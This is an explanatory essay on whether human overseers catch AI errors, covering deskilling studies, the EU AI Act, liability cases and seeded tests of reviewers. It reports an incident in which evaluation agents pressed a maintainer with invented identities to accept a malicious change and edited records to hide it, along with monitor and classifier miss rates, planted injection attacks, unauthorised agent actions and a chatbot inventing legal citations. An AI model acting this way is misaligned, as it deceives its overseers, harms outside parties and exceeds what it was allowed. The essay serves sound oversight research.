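Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* to see whether participants ever found out the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments in which they did. Explanations were associated with losses relative to the better of the human or the AI alone when participants got no such feedback (−0.31), and with gains when they did (+0.30), although the second estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain.

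A plausible reading is that people can learn which explanations to believe only by finding out when they were wrong. Berger and colleagues caution that none of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. They also think the usual design makes people look worse than they are, because a typical participant had one session, no practice and about 30 cases.

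Many overseers work under conditions close to that design. The hospital's doctors learn about a missed dose only if a patient or pharmacist reports it, probably weeks later. A doctor who has signed thousands of letters may therefore have had very little practice at telling good drafts from bad ones.

### More output than anyone can read

In Lijo's model, doctors who spend one minute on each letter catch 63 of the hospital's 100 wrong doses a month, and the other 37 reach patients.

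Now suppose the assistant drafts twice as many letters and the hospital adds no doctors. Each letter gets 30 seconds of review, the catch rate falls to 39%, and 121 of the 200 wrong doses get through. Doubling the output more than triples the number of patients at risk, even though the doctors work just as hard and the assistant is just as accurate.

Agents can act too fast for a person to review their actions. Knight Capital's faulty software sent an average of nearly 1,500 orders a second, so no one could have approved them individually. More often, an agent works slowly enough for a person to follow, but there are too many agents or the work goes on too long.

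An incident in July 2026 shows how this happens even among specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models to measure how well agents could solve it. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the models' full capabilities.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Staff later catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They have found no evidence of real-world harm.

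The agents' unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour, but the alert had come up to three days after the behaviour began.

Reading the full record of every run would have been impractical. If each record took one person two hours, all 122 would take 244 hours, or about six working weeks. AISI's investigators combined automated scanning with expert analysis when they reviewed the runs afterwards. The institute acknowledges that it had no real-time monitoring built for the evaluation, which might have caught or stopped the agents earlier. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

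### The maintainer who refused

A person did stop the most serious attempt. One agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and used several invented identities to press a maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. In a related attempt, a member of the public was suspicious of the agent's code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

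The maintainer was in a much better position than the people running the evaluation. A maintainer can read the proposed code instead of relying on its author's description. Nothing enters the project without approval, so a maintainer who has doubts can keep a change out by doing nothing. The maintainer was also judging one proposed change, probably to familiar code, while AISI had 122 runs to follow.

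This refusal is good evidence that human review can stop a capable agent, including one actively trying to deceive the reviewer, but a single case is little evidence of how often review would succeed. AISI credits human judgement and ordinary security practice with preventing the worst outcomes, but warns that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It does not expect vigilance to stop a more capable agent reliably.

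The agent considered adopting a new identity and trying again, and an agent can repeat an attempt with far less effort than a person can. If it approached 20 maintainers, and each independently had a 95% chance of refusing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one said yes.

### Whether overseers lose their skill

A competent overseer may become less competent over time. Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they no longer used, and the best-known evidence that AI could have this effect comes from a study of Polish doctors.

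*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI system marks possible growths on the screen, and the centres used it on some days but not others.

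Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

The measurement is closely related to oversight because the doctor's own search is the only safeguard when the AI fails to mark a growth. A doctor who searches less well alone will probably also catch fewer of the growths the AI misses.

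However, the study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may have mattered. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per patient did not change.

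Doctors with decades of experience are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may just have searched less carefully on the days without AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the researchers suggest continuous exposure to AI can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. If so, the doctors could presumably return to their earlier habit of searching carefully.

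A later trial in Norway supports that interpretation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of patients in whom they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

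| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors found more growths while using it, but kept no clear advantage afterward.

The Norwegian result does not clearly contradict the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but temporary. They also counted only growths of 5 mm or more, so they would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in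 unaided detection, but the doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which would have hidden a loss.

People who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill themselves. Anthropic's researchers asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task and prompted a randomly chosen half to use an AI assistant. According to Scientific American, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to oversee a coding agent. But the trial measured what people learned from one task, and an engineer who wanted to learn could use the assistant differently.

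Skills may fade over a much longer time than any of these studies lasted. In 2018, information systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila described a group of accountants who had relied on automated software, without AI, for more than a decade. When their firm took the software away, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

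## What the law asks of overseers, and who is held responsible

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to do more than appoint an overseer for systems it classes as high-risk. If an appointment were enough, an organisation could comply even if its overseer missed most errors. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The hospital's assistant might fall outside these groups if it only drafts letters, but it can still illustrate what the rules would require.

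### Whether an overseer can replace a feasible repair

The Act ranks safety measures much as the ISO/IEC guide does. *Article 9*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires providers, the companies that develop or supply a system, to deal with risks in this order:

1. Eliminate or reduce them through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add measures to mitigate and control the risks they cannot eliminate.
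3. Give deployers (the organisations that use the system) information and, where appropriate, training.

The signing doctor's review belongs to the second step. So, on a plain reading, a supplier may not rely on the doctor to catch a fault that the supplier could feasibly remove. If having the assistant copy doses from the prescribing record would stop it from writing wrong ones, the supplier should make that change.

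The wording leaves a supplier some room to argue. The first step is "elimination or reduction", so a supplier that halved the number of wrong doses might claim to have done enough, although it would still have to explain why going further wasn't feasible. The article does not mention cost, but a supplier could argue that an expensive repair goes beyond the "adequate" design the Act requires. Lawmakers also softened this duty from an earlier version of the Act, which would have made providers reduce risks as far as possible.

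The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who decides this. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, providers assess their own compliance.

Providers must also test their systems before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set in advance. These thresholds apply to the AI system, and the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. But the tests must show that the system meets the Act's other requirements, including that people can oversee it effectively. If a provider relies on doctors to catch wrong doses, a regulator could therefore reasonably ask it to show that they do. No court has yet had to decide whether the Act requires such evidence.

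### What overseers must be able to do

*Article 14*, also on the European Commission's site, describes the overseer's job. Oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
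- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

A doctor might be able to do all of this and still miss most wrong doses. The requirement on automation bias is especially weak, because a doctor can know about the bias and still trust the draft over the record.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm. Even where the rule applies, two people comparing the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

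The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, give them the necessary support, and monitor the system. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, as the Act defines the term, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The article sets no minimum time per case, although "support" could reasonably include enough time to check.

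Some companies seem to be preparing poorly for these duties. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who has the job, but an auditor would learn more by asking the doctors how they do it. The system's logs, which deployers must keep for at least six months, could also be more useful than a chart. If they included both the drafts and the signed letters, the hospital could count how many doses its doctors had corrected.

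None of these duties applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The dates changed partly because writing the technical standards took longer than planned.

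The same amendment weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who used AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to help staff develop that understanding, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems will still need competent overseers once Article 26 applies.

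### Assumptions that fail in practice

The EDPS published its report on human oversight in September 2025. It lists twelve assumptions that it considers flawed, including the idea, discussed earlier, that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. It illustrates most of them with real cases:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon's symptom checker, used in a UK health service, missed some serious conditions, such as heart attacks |
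| A decision is not automated if a person makes it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool's predictions of who would reoffend |
| Overseers have the authority to disagree | An advisory group could not change the algorithm the UK exams regulator used to set grades in 2020 |
| Overseers intend to prevent harm | Australian welfare staff, working to volume targets, issued automated debt notices without proper review |

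Other assumptions on the list are that overseers know what to do, can take over at short notice and have the means to override the system. The EDPS also doubts that explanations reliably improve oversight, or that people and machines together do better than either alone.

The cases show that these assumptions can fail, but not how often they do, since the EDPS presumably chose them because something had gone wrong. The Durham example is also ambiguous, because police who often follow a prediction may simply agree with it.

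An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre provides stronger evidence about overseers' intentions. It involved 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI that either was or was not designed to reduce bias. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A lender's overseer could therefore have the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires but use them mainly to protect the lender.

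Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can sometimes avoid the restriction by adding a person, whether or not that person catches any errors. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that companies can do this by setting up a human review department. The EU's highest court made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

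### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Green found similar loopholes in the 41 policies he surveyed. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that people keep discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that such policies let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm their algorithms cause.

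Green proposes putting the burden of proof on government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review its case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Testing the catch rate before launch could delay useful systems. Suppose the hospital's doctors, writing unaided, would send out 40 wrong doses a month, while the assistant would draft 100. If the doctors caught 85% of the assistant's errors, only 15 a month would reach patients, so delaying the launch for a three-month test would result in 75 extra wrong doses. But the hospital does not know the catch rate before the test. If it were 30%, 70 wrong doses a month would reach patients, and launching without the test would add 90 over three months. A small pilot, with a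 pharmacist checking every signed letter, would provide the evidence at less risk to patients.

Lawmakers in the United States have mostly not followed Green. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a person in the loop is quickly becoming their default safeguard for AI in government, in the White House's policy framework and in new state laws.

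### Reasons for human review besides catching errors

Some people want human review even if it catches few errors. Green acknowledges that it can matter for dignity and justice in individual cases. Someone who loses a disability benefit may want to explain their situation to a person who can understand it and change the decision. They may also want a named official to answer for the outcome, which a program cannot do.

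These are good reasons to involve a person, but they do not show that a defective system is safe. To satisfy them, the person must also do more than sign. A caseworker who approves 200 refusals in an afternoon has not listened to anyone, and an official who must give reasons for a decision needs to understand it.

An appeal can provide information that routine review lacks. For example, a claimant may know that the system has counted someone else's income, which the file would not have shown the caseworker. Under Article 26, deployers of many high-risk systems will have to tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them, which should help them decide whether to appeal. However, a patient who receives a plausible but outdated dose has no reason to complain. Appeals help only people who realise that something is wrong and have the time and confidence to object.

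Accountability can also go wrong if the official who answers for the decision had little control over it.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when the system fails. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and its makers, at the operator's expense.

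One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. Early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had put up with a recurring filter fault for weeks. The operators did make the accident worse, so Elish asks how much of the blame should have gone to the people who designed and ran the plant.

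Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software fault made it report that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of investigation had already implicated the manufacturer. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has worked out what the operator could have known.

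Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, although she expects one to influence the other. Applying her concept also requires judging how much control the operator had. The decision to prosecute Uber's safety operator but not the company fits the concept only partly, because the operator could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

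Tesla blamed the driver, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the company's marketing encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's pre-trial opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video, later revealed to have been staged. The video included the statement that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

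In August 2025, a Miami jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. According to the defence law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, this was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. In 2023, Tesla had won two jury trials over Autopilot crashes.

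McGee had considerable control over what happened, so the driver's share of the fault does not look like a moral crumple zone. The jury still made a large award against Tesla. Jurors had time to study the car's design and how Tesla had sold it, just as investigators had time to study the Therac-25. But few crashes get that much scrutiny, because most disputes are settled or never reach court.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the award in February 2026, but Tesla has appealed and the amount may still fall. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation asked the appeals court to strike out the punitive damages, arguing in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. That finding does not by itself rule out punitive damages, because they depend on how Tesla behaved, and a company can behave very badly and still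 cause less than half of the harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have been less willing to divide the blame when lawyers file citations invented by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. When the lawyer asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were. A colleague signed the filing without checking them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after others could not find them. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using AI, but said lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

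Under US federal rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that the legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, whereas the doctor's signature may have no such legal meaning. Lawyers also have the authority to remove a citation, and can usually find out in minutes whether a case exists. This gives them much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island had, so it is fair to hold them responsible.

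That might be less true of a junior lawyer whose firm required AI drafts and left no time to check them. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them for possible discipline, but did not sanction their firm. One of the three had added ChatGPT's citations, and the other two had put their names to filings without verifying them. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court official ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 but did not penalise the individual lawyers. Penalising a firm gives it a reason to check how its staff work, provided it could have prevented the mistake.

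The threat of sanctions has not stopped lawyers from filing invented citations. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* said that fines and embarrassment were evidently not deterring them. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded several hundred cases of invented material in courts around the world, many involving people without a lawyer. These cases do not give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers caught before filing. But they show that some overseers skip even an easy check when their own reputation is at stake.

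### Who has a reason to repair the defect

None of these rulings made an AI developer pay for the invented citations, because the developers were not parties to the cases. If only the person who signs a filing is liable for its errors, the developer has no direct legal reason to fix the defect, though it may still lose customers to a more accurate rival.

Suppose ten hospitals use the letter-writing assistant, and 15 wrong doses a month reach patients at each. If each mistake causes $10,000 of harm on average, the total is $18 million a year. The supplier could remove the defect for $5 million. (All these figures are invented.) The repair is clearly worthwhile, but whether anyone pays for it could depend on who bears the losses:

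- **The doctors:** They have a strong reason to check, but little power to make the supplier change its product.
- **The hospitals:** Each loses $1.8 million a year. They could pay for the repair together or threaten to leave, but each would prefer the others to pay.
- **The supplier, for a third:** It loses about $6 million a year, so the repair pays for itself in ten months.
- **The supplier, for everything:** It has the strongest reason to repair the defect, but the hospitals have less reason to check the letters.

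Sharing liability therefore helps if each side's share is large enough to affect its behaviour. Bearing a third of the losses might not be enough to make a company carry out a $50 million repair, which is one argument for punitive damages when a company has knowingly left a dangerous defect in place. But too much liability could drive a useful product off the market. In the Tesla appeal, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies object to what they describe as a new duty to add non-standard safety features to cars. Whether such a duty would be reasonable depends on what each feature costs and how many crashes it prevents.

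Good overseers weaken the supplier's incentive to repair the system. If the doctors caught 99% of the wrong doses instead of 85%, the yearly harm would fall to $1.2 million, and the supplier's third of that would no longer justify a $5 million repair within any reasonable time. Checking that carefully takes the doctors much longer, but the supplier is liable only for harm from the errors they miss, so it does not pay for the extra hours unless the hospitals negotiate a lower price.

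Regulators can order a repair without waiting for a lawsuit. In December 2023, after a federal investigation, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers are paying attention. Lawmakers can also limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. A Florida bill would have done so, but it died in committee in March 2026, according to Electrek.

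The EU is about to put more of the cost on suppliers. Its revised product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party was also at fault. A patient harmed by a wrong dose could claim the full amount from the supplier even if the doctor should have caught the error. The supplier could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital, and its contract might require the hospital to check every letter and cover any claims.

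## How to test an overseer, and when to narrow or replace the role

The hospital can measure what share of wrong doses its doctors catch, though no law sets a minimum. The most direct way to measure it is a seeded test, in which someone slips known errors into the doctors' ordinary work and counts how many they stop.

### Planting known errors

Airports already test their security screeners this way. *Threat Image Projection*, a page by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes software that adds images of guns and explosives to X-rays of passengers' real bags and records whether the screener spots them.

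In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags contained one. Screeners knew about the tests. They learned immediately whether they had found a planted item, and then had to examine the bag again without it.

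To check whether the scores were meaningful, the researchers compared them with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted images also found more real items, but screeners overall found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may recognise ones they have seen before. A seeded test can therefore show who is better at the job, or whether a team is improving, but it can overstate how many real errors people catch.

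The hospital could make its test more realistic by planting wrong doses that the assistant has actually written, rather than invented ones. It would tell the doctors that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which drafts. Its software would have to hold back every letter with a planted error, even after a doctor signed it, and then return the original draft for a proper check.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to test their own staff with planted problems, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor. They point out that US clinical laboratories must already process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to the laboratory. Outside researchers have planted attacks to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what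 those monitors flag.

Where the tester plants an error affects what the test measures. A wrong dose planted in a letter on a doctor's screen tests only whether the doctor notices it. At the AI companies, less than 0.01% of agents' activity reaches a dedicated human safety reviewer, so most planted errors would never reach one. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting errors throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people.

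The test should also record how long a correction takes. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours.

### How many planted errors are enough

If doctors catch a share c of errors, the chance that they catch n planted errors in a row is cⁿ. Doctors who catch 99% of errors have just under a 5% chance of catching 299 in a row, and worse doctors have a lower chance. So if a hospital's doctors catch 299 planted errors without a miss, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that their catch rate is at least 99%.

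Allowing a few misses requires a longer test:

| Catch rate to demonstrate | Planted errors needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Doctors have to be considerably better than the standard to pass reliably. Those who catch exactly 99% of errors would pass the 299-error test only 5% of the time, and even those who catch 99.9% would fail it about a quarter of the time. Poor performance shows up much sooner, since doctors who catch 85% would, on average, miss one of the first seven errors.

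The calculation holds only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. If all 299 were tenfold overdoses, the result would not show how well the overseer catches outdated doses, which are harder to spot. A hospital with a separate limit for each kind of error needs to test each kind separately.

The result also describes the doctors as a group. If 40 doctors share 299 planted errors, each sees seven or eight, far too few to judge anyone individually. Buser and colleagues found that a rough ranking required about 100 images per screener. A ranking reliable enough to justify consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, required between 159 and 324 images in six months, and in the last period they studied, 82% of screeners had seen too few.

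Planting errors also makes people better at finding them, because errors become more common. If the hospital planted 299 in one month, its doctors would see about 400 wrong doses instead of 100. Spreading them over six months would reduce the distortion, but the doctors' catch rate might still fall once the test ended. Airports avoid this by planting images continuously, partly to keep screeners used to finding things.

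Finally, the hospital has to count objections to correct letters. The airport's software did not record false alarms in a usable form, so Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the best screeners recognized threats more accurately or were just more suspicious.

### Checking signed letters and reading the logs

Seeded tests cover only the errors someone thought to plant. To find others, a pharmacist could take a random sample of signed letters and work out the doses and allergies from the patients' records, without knowing what the doctor had changed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar exercise for research done by AI systems. Companies would look back at randomly selected outputs and record any defects, how serious they were, how long they took to find and whether a person had reviewed the work.

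This kind of re-review is good at exposing a weak check but poor at proving that a strict target has been met. If the doctors catch 85% of wrong doses, a sample of 4,000 signed letters has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong dose. To show that no more than 1 signed letter in 20,000 contains a wrong dose, the pharmacist would have to check about 60,000 letters, which is everything the hospital sends in three months, and find no errors. The pharmacist will also miss some errors.

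Computer logs are cheaper and cover every letter. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

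But the logs can be misleading when there is nothing to compare them with. A doctor may work faster because of practice, or take ten minutes over a letter because the phone rang. If the doctors changed the dose in 100 letters a month, their override rate would match the assistant's error rate, even if all 100 original doses had been correct. Targets make the problem worse, since a doctor who has to spend a minute on each letter can open it and look away. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn that employers could use such monitoring to assess staff rather than to improve oversight.

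The logs are most useful for deciding where to look. If one clinic's doctors have stopped opening the prescribing record, the pharmacist should take more of the sample from that clinic. The ICO also mentions "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information, but only as an option. It would be better to require some form of seeded test wherever the case for using a system depends on a person catching its errors.

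### Why a changed model needs a new test

A catch rate applies only to the people and the system it was measured on. Suppose an update to the hospital's assistant eliminates tenfold overdoses but not outdated doses. The assistant would be more accurate, but the doctors' catch rate would fall even if they worked as before, because the remaining errors would be harder to catch.

Accuracy alone does not show how much checking a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

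*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring again after every change of model or supplier, and after any further training, because each can change how often the system and its checker fail on the same cases. For the same reason, the hospital should repeat the test if it changes the assistant's instructions or the records it reads. When the model changes, the hospital would also need to plant new errors, since a test built from the old model's mistakes could miss the new model's.

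### What to change when the overseer fails the test

Suppose the hospital's doctors catch 85% of planted errors and the hospital needs them to catch 99%. The hospital could try several remedies, some backed by much stronger evidence than others.

**Overseers may judge better when they make fewer, larger decisions.** One sign of this is that Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people with relevant expertise had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. These are opinions from four small workshops, and the researchers did not measure whether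 selective checking caught more errors. Selective checking also leaves some work unchecked, so the hospital would need a reliable way to tell which letters are safe to skip.

**Limits on workload.** Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, people who screen cabin bags at EU airports should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes of other work or rest. The rule is easy to enforce, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, says that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time. Such a limit can prevent exhaustion, but it will not help a doctor who lacks the information to recognise a wrong dose.

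The hospital could give doctors independent information by showing the prescribing record beside each draft. Asking doctors to commit to a view first may not be enough, since it did not protect the doctors who classified heart sounds. Keeping the sources separate has better support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement performed better than conventional reading.

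The hospital could restrict the assistant by having it leave the dose blank for the most dangerous drugs. Doctors would then fill in those doses themselves and could make mistakes, but the hospital at least knows how to estimate those mistakes.

**Reversible actions.** *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important factor in deciding how much a system may do alone, because an error that people can undo causes a setback instead of lasting harm. It suggests that an accountable person set limits in advance, let the system act quickly within them, and have people check a sample of its actions afterwards. This suits a coding agent that edits files with a saved history. It suits letters less well, although a two-hour delay before sending would give a doctor time to withdraw one.

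Software could first compare every dose with the prescribing record and stop any letter that differs. It would not get tired or bored, and the doctors could concentrate on what it couldn't check. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends automating low-risk actions, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and verifying high-risk ones through an independent channel.

Of these, restricting use and comparing doses automatically should help the hospital most, because neither depends on a doctor's attention. However, most organisations cannot check their AI's work against a simple record, so they would have to check it with another AI system, whose errors are harder to predict.

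### Anthropic's results with automatic approval

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on replacing routine human approvals with an AI check. Its classifier for Claude Code blocked far more of the dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. The company also ran tests that did not depend on paid testers.

In one test of an Anthropic classifier, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested the classifier with both the shared attacks and attacks Anthropic had never seen. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

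Part of that improvement comes from attacks Anthropic had been able to study. On the attacks it had not seen, the new version of the classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed only about 2% of those the old one had caught. So the classifier had learned something that applied beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier, so neither figure estimates how often it fails in ordinary use.

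In another test, the company Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material the agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks, so most of the protection came from the models rather than the permission checks.

An earlier test gave a worse result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 real cases in which an agent attempted an action its user had not authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

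People had already caught some of those 52 cases, which were in the test because an Anthropic employee had refused the action. Anthropic accepted that for users who approve every action carefully, switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression". Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter. Its first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the cases, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full system.

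### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

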